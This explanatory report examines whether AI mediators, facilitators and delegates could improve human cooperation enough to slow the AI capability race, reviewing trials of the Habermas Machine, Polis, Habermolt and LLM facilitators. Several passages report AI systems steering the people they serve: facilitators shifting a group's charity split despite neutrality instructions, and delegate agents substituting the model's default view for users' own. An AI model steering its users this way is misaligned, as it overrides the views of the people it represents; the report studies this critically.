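# Can AI assistants improve human cooperation enough to reduce the pressure for more capable AI?

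## What the proposal claims and what must hold for it to work

Cooperation tools are AI systems that people use to reach, improve or keep agreements. Some draft a compromise text for a group that disagrees, some help run a discussion, and some bargain on one person's behalf.

Some researchers hope that such tools could not only settle ordinary disputes but also ease the capability race, in which the companies and governments that develop AI each build more capable AI faster than they would choose to if the others held back. In the narrow version of the proposal, the rivals themselves use the tools to find a deal on the pace of development that they would otherwise miss or not trust. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes this version, with automated negotiation helping AI companies and nations commit to alternatives to racing. In the broad version, whole societies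 get better at settling their problems, so fewer of those problems seem to need more capable AI, and governments have less to fear from one another. Both versions end with a developer or state choosing to slow or limit the development of more capable AI.

### The kinds of tool

An AI mediator takes in the views of several parties and proposes a text or deal for all of them. For example, six flatmates who disagree about overnight guests could each tell the system privately what they want, and it would propose a house rule that all six might agree to. A group statement is a short text that expresses what the members of a group can jointly endorse. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known system that drafts such statements.

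An AI facilitator guides how a live discussion runs without deciding its result. At a school meeting about a phone ban, it might point out that three parents have not spoken yet. An AI delegate speaks or bargains in place of one person or organisation. For example, a tenant's assistant might negotiate next year's lease with the landlord.

Suppose the tenant plans to stay two years anyway and the landlord fears having an empty flat. A two-year lease at a slightly lower rent then suits both of them better than a one-year renewal. In bargaining theory, switching to it is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. It also raises the joint gains, the total benefit the deal gives all parties, however they divide it. People regularly miss deals like this, often because neither side wants to be the first to reveal what it wants. *Using AI to enhance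 societal decision making*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that a negotiation tool might simulate thousands of hours of bargaining before proposing a deal.

Other tools help people keep an agreement they have already made. For example, two farms that share a well could let a program read both water meters and report only whether either farm has taken more than its share.

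### Origin of the idea

The research programme behind most of this began with *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). The paper proposed a new field, cooperative AI, which it defined as research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Allan Dafoe was then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and most of his co-authors worked at DeepMind.

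They argued that AI research had focused too much on games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, go and two-player poker. Such situations are rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two moves each and rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet the team found that around 10 to 15 percent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with about 2 percent in economics papers.

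The agenda divides the skills of cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Commitment covers ways to overcome the temptation to back out of a deal later, which will matter a lot for AI developers. Much of the paper is about machines that cooperate, but one branch is about tools that help people cooperate with each other, such as language translation, reputation systems and algorithms for group decisions. The paper's two worked examples are self-driving cars and pandemic preparedness.

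Dafoe and colleagues take what the parties fundamentally want as given, so a cooperation tool in their sense helps people get more of what they already want. A mediator could not find a deal between two governments that care only about being ahead of each other, but it might find one if each also feared an accident that would hurt both.

Work on AI that helps humans cooperate has grown since the 2020 paper. In a 2021 comment in *Nature*, excerpted by the University of Waterloo, Dafoe and five co-authors called for more research on "social tools and infrastructure that promote cooperation". The 2020 paper also led to the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation, according to GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary page from Dafoe's old research centre. The foundation held a retreat on the subject in 2025. Its *AI-Facilitated Human Cooperation* lists what the participants would count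 as success: accurate common knowledge of the big challenges, governments that respond to pressing needs within days, solutions to gridlocked problems, and policies that regularly win supermajority approval. These are mostly improvements to democracy. The claim that they would lead rival AI developers to hold back needs separate evidence.

### What drives the race

How much the tools could help depends on what pushes developers to build more capable AI. At least three things do, and cooperation tools could affect each differently.

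The most obvious source of pressure for more capable AI is fear of a rival. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement of AI models. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the call (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

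Amodei argues, however, that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, quotes blunter statements by President Trump from the same month ("whoever wins AI wins") and by the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent ("There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this").

The Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, saw the American calls to slow down as another attempt to contain China. Better communication between the two sides might reduce some of that suspicion, but some of it is accurate. Amodei does want to preserve the American lead, and Anthropic has argued in a policy paper that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". A mediator cannot remove this conflict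 of aims by improving communication, because both sides already understand it correctly.

Commercial return is a separate pressure. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic was advertising a total addressable market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. (A total addressable market is the revenue a company could earn if it won every possible customer.) *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with competition at home and abroad and pushback from the White House. Companies can resist the commercial pressure to some extent. Altman put off OpenAI's own share sale past 2026, citing safety work, and Berkowitz guessed that the companies may face a choice between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches". An agreement among competitors could reduce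 the fear of losing customers to faster companies, but it would do little about the wish to sell a better product sooner, which a company with no competitors would also have.

Another source of pressure for more capable AI is the belief that some problems need it. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions losing a father to a disease that became curable a few years later. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes moving from biology to AI in 2014, expecting AI to eventually be the most effective way to speed up medical research. This motive doesn't depend on rivalry, because diseases such as cancer would still need cures even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other completely.

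Cooperation tools can relieve this third pressure only where the problem is itself a failure to cooperate. War is mostly such a failure, and climate change largely is, since countries have to divide the cost of cutting emissions. Disease is partly one. Finding a drug is a scientific problem, but the pandemic case in Dafoe and colleagues consists largely of things governments already know how to do but fail to do together, such as sharing outbreak data, pooling reserves of supplies and paying for vaccine development. Better agreements might therefore provide a fair share of what people hope to get from stronger AI, and provide it sooner, though the share is smallest for the medical hopes that Amodei puts first.

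Anthropic has already shown some restraint without any of these tools. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the company now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on improving the next one, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may have several reasons for the difference, but on its own it accepts roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait that it would accept if its competitors had to wait too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is still racing and that this induces others to race.

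### The chain of conditions

For cooperation tools to produce restraint, six things have to hold.

1. The tools raise agreement. People who use one endorse a common text, or close a deal, more often than they would have without it.
2. The agreed decisions are better. A statement so vague that everybody signs it meets the first condition and fails this one.
3. The tools do not narrow or steer the views behind the decisions. Homogenization is the narrowing of the range of views, ideas or wording in a population because many people rely on the same or similar AI models. Steering is a shift in what a group decides that comes from the assistant and not from the members' own views and arguments.
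4. Institutions act on the results. Some council, ministry or company board has to do something it would not have done otherwise.
5. The actors who matter use the tools. For the pace of AI these are the heads of a few companies, the people who fund them, and a few governments, above all in Washington and Beijing.
6. Those actors then choose restraint. They might use a mediator happily for trade disputes and go on racing. They may also want restraint and still refuse it for lack of verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

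Researchers can test the first three conditions on volunteers in an afternoon. The results, such as strangers agreeing on a statement about local taxes, are weak evidence about the last two, which concern a small number of powerful people with a great deal to lose.

In September 2026, four competitors who rarely agree endorsed the same general direction in one day, with no reported mediator. This is a hint that, for the narrow version of the proposal, the first condition may not be the main difficulty. The four had yet to agree on what "slow" would mean, and a drafting tool might well help with that. But *Pacing the Frontier* had already identified a different gap, the world's lack of technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing the whole frontier.

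All six conditions also have a deadline, because an agreement to slow down is worth much less once the systems it was supposed to delay exist. 80,000 Hours warns that waiting for the market to supply good decision-making tools could mean getting them after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can). Its guide counts only a handful of projects building such tools and suggests that a few hundred more people should join. Meanwhile, AI development is moving quickly. According to the July statement, leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research itself.

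### Why the chain is weaker than its links

Suppose each of the six conditions has an 80 percent chance of holding, and that they are independent, so that learning about one tells you nothing about the others. The chance that all six hold is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26,

or about 26 percent. Give the deadline an 80 percent chance as well and the figure drops to 21 percent. The 80 is only an illustration, and a generous one for some of the links. If five stay at 80 and one (restraint, say) falls to 30, the total is about 10 percent. For the six together to have an even chance, each would need about 89 percent.

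That result depends heavily on assuming that the conditions are independent. The correct rule multiplies the chance of the first condition by the chance of the second *given that the first holds*, then by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. With six conditions at 80 percent each, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 80 percent, if they all hold or fail together, down to zero, if there is always at least one failure.

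There are good reasons to expect some of the links to hold or fail together. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a path from low-stakes uses to high-stakes ones, with the tools gaining legitimacy and support on the way. If that happened, success in town halls would make ministries more likely to act and national leaders more likely to try the tools. The general level of trust could also affect every link at once. If the future is equally likely to be trusting, with every link at 95 percent, or suspicious, with every link at 65 percent, each link still averages 80 percent, but the chance that all six hold rises to about 41 percent. The calculation also covers only one route to restraint, but the narrow and broad versions of the proposal are partly separate routes, and one might work even if the other fails.

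Other links can conflict with each other. An assistant that nudges people towards its own draft will raise agreement by steering them, so a strong result on the first condition can be evidence against the third. Timing can also create a conflict, because more capable models should make better mediators and delegates, but restraint would postpone those models. The tools would come too late if they became good enough only at a dangerous level of capability.

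Cooperation can even speed up a race. Dafoe and colleagues note that adding a third player to a conflict usually gives two of the players a reason to cooperate, if only against the third. Amodei's November essay proposes common rules for American developers and, as Mowshowitz reports, responds to the worry about China partly by backing three bills meant to hold China back. If American companies used an excellent mediator to agree on a pace among themselves on those terms, Beijing could reasonably respond by speeding up.

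## Drafting a statement that a divided group will endorse

The best evidence that AI can raise agreement comes from a simple task in which an AI mediator writes a group statement for a few people who disagree about a policy. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested one such mediator, the Habermas Machine, in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

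The machine mediates between members of the group, who write to it privately and never talk to each other.

### From private opinions to a shared draft

A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. A second, smaller model, called the reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the statements. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.

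The members themselves rank several drafts chosen this way, and the same voting rule determines the group's favourite. Each member then writes a private critique of it. The machine uses the critiques to write revised drafts, which the members also rank. Finally, they choose between the winning first draft and the winning revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The drafting model was trained on statements that earlier groups, 2,473 people in all, had rated highly, and the reward model was trained on those groups' rankings. This training made a large difference. The machine was built on Chinchilla, a model from 2022, but it did better than the newer and larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was given only written instructions.

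*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version and includes an example draft about speed limits. Two people were mostly content with the current limits, and a third wanted lower ones to cut pollution and deaths. The draft described the current limits as appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how speed affects fuel use and pollution. It mentioned the third person's concern about pollution but did not propose lower limits.

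The 2022 version held no election. Its reward model scored how much each member would agree with a draft, and a formula combined the scores:

W = ( (1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of members, uᵢ is the predicted agreement of member i, and α sets how much extra weight goes to the least satisfied members. At α = 0, W is the plain average, and as α grows, W approaches the score of the least satisfied member. At α = 1, W is defined separately as the geometric mean. Suppose one draft would get 7 out of 7 from four members and 2 from the fifth, while another would get 5 from everyone. The first draft wins on the average, 6 to 5, but the second wins if only the least satisfied member's score counts, 5 to 2.

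In practice, Bakker and colleagues found that the choice of α did not reliably change how people rated the statements. For about 41 percent of the questions that split a group, the model produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The statements also depended on who had contributed. When the team left out some members' opinions without telling them, those members agreed with the statement about half a point less on the seven-point scale, though they rated its quality about the same.

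The later design uses voting instead of scores because averaging scores assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and it can reward people who exaggerate. A ranking records only the order in which a person prefers the drafts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of averaging in the 2022 design in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up in which much of the same team answers common objections.

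### How the voting rule picks a winner

One problem with rankings is that majority preferences can be circular. Suppose nine people rank three drafts. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

In pairwise comparisons, draft A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so whichever draft wins, a majority would have preferred a different one.

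The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, settles this by comparing chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, measured by the number of people on the winning side. For example, B doesn't beat A directly, but B beats C with 7 votes and C beats A with 5, so the chain from B to A has strength 5. For each pair of drafts, the method finds the strongest chain in each direction and ranks the draft with the stronger chain higher.

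| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path back | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 6 | B to C to A: 5 | A |
| A and C | A to B to C: 6 | C to A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B to C: 7 | C to A to B: 5 | B |

A wins because it is ahead of both other drafts. When three drafts beat each other in a circle, this has the same result as ignoring the narrowest majority, which here is the 5 to 4 for C over A.

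The Schulze method also keeps nearly identical candidates from splitting the vote. This matters more when a language model writes the candidates, because it tends to write the same thing several times in slightly different words. Suppose A comes in two nearly identical versions, and its four supporters divide two and two over which they prefer. If only first choices counted, B would now win with three votes, but under the Schulze method a version of A still wins.

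### What the trials found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to act as mediator. The mediators got instructions and a generous bonus each time the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time.

That is a modest lead over amateurs. The test compared only first drafts, without the critique round, and a professional mediator who could revise might do better. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average against 105), though members still endorsed them more strongly after the team adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine's larger practical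 advantage may be speed, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

The critique round helped. In three separate sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 percent of the time. People might favour whatever they have just worked on, so the team ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but some of the new drafts did not use them. Members ranked the drafts that used the critiques above those that did not.

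Members also moved towards each other on the issue itself. The team measured agreement by taking the share of a group on one side of a question and subtracting the share on the other, so a group split 4 to 1 scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides typically moves it by 40, so the average effect is roughly equal to one member switching in one group out of five. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. People said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 percent of rounds and had not changed in 60 percent.

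In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a group statement, and their division score did not change. The drafted compromise therefore had an effect that reading opinions alone did not, but it may not have to come from a machine. In the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, the team saw similar convergence, which suggests that much of the effect comes from private mediation itself.

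The machine's revised statements gave minority opinions extra weight, but people's own positions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The team estimated the weight using a tool that places a text on a line between "yes" and "no" to the question. First drafts gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching the minority's average share of the group, 29 percent. After the critiques the weight rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than their share, probably because the first draft leaned towards the majority and the minority had more to complain about. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

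In the 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the machine and found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. Predicting what each member would accept mattered more than how well the first draft was written. This makes it harder to use a mediator between rival AI developers, because the reward model learned from the rankings of thousands of ordinary people, and nobody has comparable data for a handful of chief executives and heads of state.

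Most of these volunteers came from an online recruitment site. To check the results on a more representative group, the 2024 team recruited 200 people with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies. The group matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, income and region, and met online for an hour a week over three weeks to discuss nine questions. Endorsement was about as high as before, and division fell again. On five of the nine questions, opinion also shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, for example, while views on Brexit did not change. The team found no sign that a slant in the machine's drafts explained the shifts.

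These results were published in 2024 from data collected in 2023, using a language model that is now several generations old. Later work has mostly examined the surrounding ideas. The 2026 follow-up adds arguments and design proposals but no new human trial. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation when told that AI would be involved, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not show them any AI drafts, so their reluctance might fade with use. But the volunteers in the trials published in 2024 had agreed to take part, so the wider public may be less enthusiastic than they were.

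### Mapping a disagreement instead of settling it

Polis, an open-source tool that dates from 2012, shows a divided group where its members disagree but does not draft a statement for them. Governments from Taiwan to Finland have used it.

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, explains how it works. An organiser seeds a topic with short statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to anyone. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then reduces the table to a flat map using principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together on the map, and k-means clustering, another standard method, divides them into groups.

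To find common ground, Polis scores each statement by multiplying together the groups' estimated rates of agreement with it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project that used Polis to collect public views on how a language model should behave, chose its statements by this score. Suppose 80 percent of participants belong to one group and 20 percent to another. A statement with 90 percent support in the large group and 20 percent in the small one has 76 percent support overall, but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement with 60 percent support in each group has less support overall but a higher score, 0.36.

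The map depends on the software more than its users may realise. Gelauff studied 119 Polis conversations with a median of 332 participants. Polis chooses between two and five groups, so it normally cannot show that participants form a single group. It reported exactly two groups in about three quarters of the conversations. Polis also builds each map on the previous one. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched in only 70 of 112 conversations, though neither number is necessarily right. For much of its history, Polis has also been designed to favour statements that others agreed with when choosing what to show participants. With ten votes each and all else equal, a statement everyone agreed with gets 121 times the priority of one everyone disagreed with. Participants could easily overestimate how much agreement there was.

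In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) also use a language model, but they produce a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other, instead of a single text. They prove that the slate represents people in proportion to their numbers. They use the model to predict how well a given statement captures a given person's view, and to write the statement that best suits some part of the group.

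Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, with each statement representing 20. The method scores a statement by the lowest rating it gets among the 20 people who rate it highest, and looks for the statement with the highest score. It adds that statement to the slate, assigns it to those 20 people, and repeats with the remaining 80 until everyone has a statement. This guarantees that no 20 people would all rate some other statement at or above a given level while each rates their assigned statement below that level.

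The proof is by contradiction. If 20 such people existed, there would be a first round in which the method assigned one of them a statement. All 20 were still available at that point, so the method could have picked their preferred statement, which all of them rate at or above the level. It would have picked a different statement only if the lowest rating among the 20 people assigned to it was at least as high. Either way, the person assigned in that round rated their statement at or above the level, which contradicts the complaint.

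The guarantee assumes that the language model's predictions and drafts are perfect. To test the method with a real model, Fish and colleagues collected opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents, condensed them into five statements, and asked a new sample of 100 how well their assigned statement captured their view. Of these, 84 answered "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave an answer below the middle of the scale. This is an impressive result because abortion is among the most divisive issues in American politics, but people were judging whether a statement matched what they already thought, which is much easier than accepting a compromise.

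In a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved that a weaker guarantee still holds when the model makes mistakes, and that it weakens gradually as the mistakes get larger. They also let the user set the slate's total length. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a slate with one sentence for each view would mislead a reader about the balance of opinion, so their rule gives the majority view nine tenths of the space.

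Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) on a nationally representative sample, in which participants felt better represented by a summary built with social-choice methods than by the Polis summary. But a slate only describes a group's positions and doesn't make the group less divided. Rivals who want to slow down together need one text they can all accept, so the Habermas Machine is the closer model for them. A slate or a map could still help them earlier, by showing whether they have any common ground to write down.

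### Sending an AI delegate to deliberate

All three tools need people to read, write or vote. Habermolt, a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), tries to remove that need by letting AI delegates deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. At set intervals it looks through the open debates, joins those where it judges its notes sufficient, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. It also ranks the proposed statements and can add one of its own. The website applies the Schulze method to these rankings to pick the current winner, which can change whenever a new agent joins or a user edits something.

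By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents, and the results so far give reason for caution about using agents as delegates. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than opinions written after an interview on the specific topic (0.649), though there were only 33 interview-based opinions to compare. In the worst case, 36 of 54 agents in one debate opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's default view was replacing the user's.

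Users could have corrected this, and the site sends them a weekly email pointing to something their agent has recently done. But only eight of the 91 people whose site-hosted agents had submitted opinions ever revised one.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The study replayed recorded human group discussions of a reasoning problem with language models in the members' places, and the model groups ended in full agreement more often than the people had. The main comparison used only groups in which every human had posted something, so silent members with out-of-date answers could not explain the gap. Agreement among AI delegates is therefore poor evidence that the people they represent agree.

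Habermolt also produced evidence on how vague agreed statements tend to be. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of writing a consensus statement, using two other language models as judges. The site's own method did best at producing statements that matched the participants' views, but on a five-point scale of how readily a policymaker could act on them, its statements scored 2.2 with one judge and 1.5 with the other. A single instruction to a language model to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The cost of being specific is uncertain, because the judges disagreed about it. When each method's statement went up against a plain one-shot summary, the specific version won 26 percent of comparisons with one judge and 87 percent with the other. (The site's method won 62 and 93 percent.)

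Still, some such trade-off is likely. Nearly everyone would sign "AI development should proceed responsibly", but fewer would sign "No training run above a fixed size before June", because somebody would have to give something up.

### The main criticisms and the designers' reply

Many critics object that endorsing a text is different from understanding the people who disagree with you. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's version of this objection, which is that a machine built to maximise consensus may work against what Habermas valued. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never said deliberation should be steered towards consensus.

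Tessler and colleagues replied in 2026 that a group can have common ground without sharing beliefs. The common ground can be a set of points that people accept for the sake of the discussion, or a statement that the group agrees on X and disagrees on Y, which then becomes the agenda for the next round. They added that participants in the 2024 trials often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one.

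The first part of this answer is convincing for practical purposes, because a treaty works if the parties keep it, whatever they think of each other's reasons. The second part relies on what people said about themselves. A stricter test would be to have members explain an opponent's position in words the opponent accepts.

A second criticism is that nobody checks the facts. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that a policy is free, the machine will draft a statement that treats it as free, and they will probably endorse it. The designers have acknowledged this problem since 2022, when Bakker and colleagues warned that a consensus statement could contain false information. The 2024 assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include. The 2026 reply suggests several additions, such as an AI expert that participants can question or a way for them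 to attach sourced notes to each other's claims. It also recognises that an assistant that selects the facts could determine the group's conclusion. These additions are still only proposals, so high endorsement should be taken as evidence that a group agrees, not that its decision is sound.

The participants also never meet, which is why *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure "a very controlled form of deliberation". *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democracy. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation frees people from social pressure but does little to build trust, empathy or a habit of returning favours. They say it is an open question whether a proposal needs those things to be accepted and carried out in the long run, and that resolving a conflict may need them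 more than drafting a document does. A slowdown agreement between rival AI developers would have to be drafted and then survive conflict between them. If mediation leaves the parties no more trusting than before, the agreement has to rely more heavily on verification.

In the designers' view, the machine offers scale in return. They draw on a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin, who argued that democratic procedures struggle to combine equality (every voice counts the same), participation (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (people think the issue through). A referendum achieves the first two. Online forums can have wide participation and real discussion, but organised groups tend to dominate them. A citizens' assembly is equal and thoughtful but has room for only a few people.

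An AI mediator might ease the trilemma because it can read a thousand opinions almost as easily as five. Tessler and colleagues worry, however, that a statement written to please a thousand people would be short and bland, and that people couldn't easily check whether it reflected opinions anyone had given. They suggest working in layers. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator would produce a statement for each table, merge these in groups of ten, and then merge the ten resulting statements into one. People could inspect the result at every level.

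A known weakness of layers is that a minority of participants can decide the final statement. If each level followed its majority, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters would be enough, or 216 people out of 1,000. The Habermas Machine gives outvoted members more weight than majority rule does, so the real risk is smaller. The 2024 trials don't show how much smaller, because they used groups of no more than five. The reward model may also predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would make their simulated votes count for less.

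The most serious gap for the capability race, which the 2026 reply itself raises, is that the machine relies on people telling it what they really think. Volunteers discussing the voting age for an hour have little reason to lie, but the reply leaves open whether people would take part in good faith with real political stakes. An AI company that could accept a 90-day pause between models has an obvious reason to tell the machine that its limit is 30 days.

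## Supporting a discussion before and while it happens

Members of a group using the Habermas Machine don't talk to each other, but most groups making a decision do. An AI system can prepare each person before the conversation or take part in it as a facilitator. Google DeepMind researchers published a large experiment on each approach in 2026, and preparation gave the more encouraging results.

AI facilitation is appealing partly because of its low cost. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, looked up 316 professional meeting facilitators in the United States and found typical fees of $1,500 to $3,000 a day. Hardly anyone would pay that for a ten-minute meeting, but a language model could be used in every one.

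### A facilitator in the chat

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 people to divide a real $7,200 among nine charities. Participants worked in groups of three over three rounds, with three charities in each round. Each person chose a percentage split alone, chatted with the group by text for five minutes, and then chose a split again. Groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went, so everyone had a reason to look for a split the others would accept.

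One experiment, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), all with the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The other, with 675 people, compared two facilitation strategies, both using Gemini, with having no facilitator. The summarising facilitator restated people's views and pointed out where they overlapped. The problem-spotting facilitator looked for six failures, such as one person staying silent or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and stepped in when it detected one.

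The team measured consensus with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic for agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the average squared difference between the percentages that members gave to the same charity. Dₑ is the average squared difference between all nine percentages in the round, whichever charity they were for. If the three members choose identical splits, Dₒ is zero and α is 1. If their percentages for each charity differ as much as chance would produce, α is 0. The team rescaled α so that perfect agreement scores 100 and chance agreement scores 25. For example, splits of 50/30/20, 40/40/20 and 30/30/40 score 33, while 60/20/20, 50/30/20 and 50/25/25 score 93.

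Neither strategy significantly improved consensus. The consensus score rose by an average of 28.9 points during discussions without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the problem-spotting one, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. There was little room for improvement, because the median group without a facilitator already finished on a perfect 100. The failure that the problem-spotting facilitator detected most often was agreement without good reasons, so part of its job was to slow agreement down, which put it at a disadvantage on this measure.

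### Preference, inclusion and steering

Participants still preferred the facilitated rounds, and those who cared most about the outcome were the least likely to prefer having no facilitator. In the German survey in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), people who had only read about AI-run deliberation were warier of it. But Alsobay and colleagues found that people tended to prefer whichever kind of facilitation they had just had, including none.

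When Parisi and colleagues asked people to explain their choice, the most common reason for preferring a facilitator was inclusion, with 196 comments across the two strategies. The transcripts don't support the impression that facilitators made the discussions more inclusive. The variance in how many messages each member sent, the team's measure of inequality, was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the problem-spotting one. The three humans together also sent slightly fewer messages per round with a facilitator, 14 instead of 15.

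Message counts are a crude measure of inclusion, since a person who writes only twice can still change everyone's mind. The survey after each round asked people directly whether they had felt heard, and the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either one. The feeling of inclusion appeared mainly when people explained a preference afterward.

Participants also didn't seem to mind a talkative facilitator. In the comparison of models, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 500 words in a five-minute round, while the three humans together wrote about 100 to 120. Claude Haiku wrote only 226 words, and the people in its groups wrote slightly more than those in the other groups, but participants liked it least.

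More worryingly, the facilitators changed where the money went. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Groups agreed about as much as they did without a facilitator, but on a different split of the money. The team treats this analysis as exploratory, though chance is an unlikely explanation for either shift (both p < 0.001), even after checking nine charities.

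Parisi and colleagues suspect that facilitators turn one person's unusual proposal into a reference point by repeating it. In one round with Gemini, a member suggested giving half the money to each of two animal charities and nothing to a charity for orphans, and added that this could change. Gemini restated the 50/50/0 split in five messages. It also asked twice whether the group wanted to leave something for the orphans, but within 90 seconds of the original suggestion all three members had agreed to leave nothing. They had all favoured animals from the start, so they might have chosen this split anyway.

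Repetition is probably not the whole explanation, because the problem-spotting facilitator repeated less than the summarising one but caused the larger shift for the Global Fund for Women. Both had instructions to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own, so such instructions do not guarantee a neutral effect.

### When each member knows something different

A facilitator should be more useful when the group needs information that only some members hold. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member gets some of the facts and the group can find the best option only by combining them.

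Alsobay and colleagues gave such a task to 281 groups of five, who had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member's own facts favoured the same wrong city. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew, some had a human facilitator and some had GPT-4o. The human facilitator was another recruited volunteer, not a professional. Both the human and the model got the same core instructions, which were to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of the pros and cons.

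| | No facilitator | Single message | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Group would have chosen the best city by adding up the facts it shared | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

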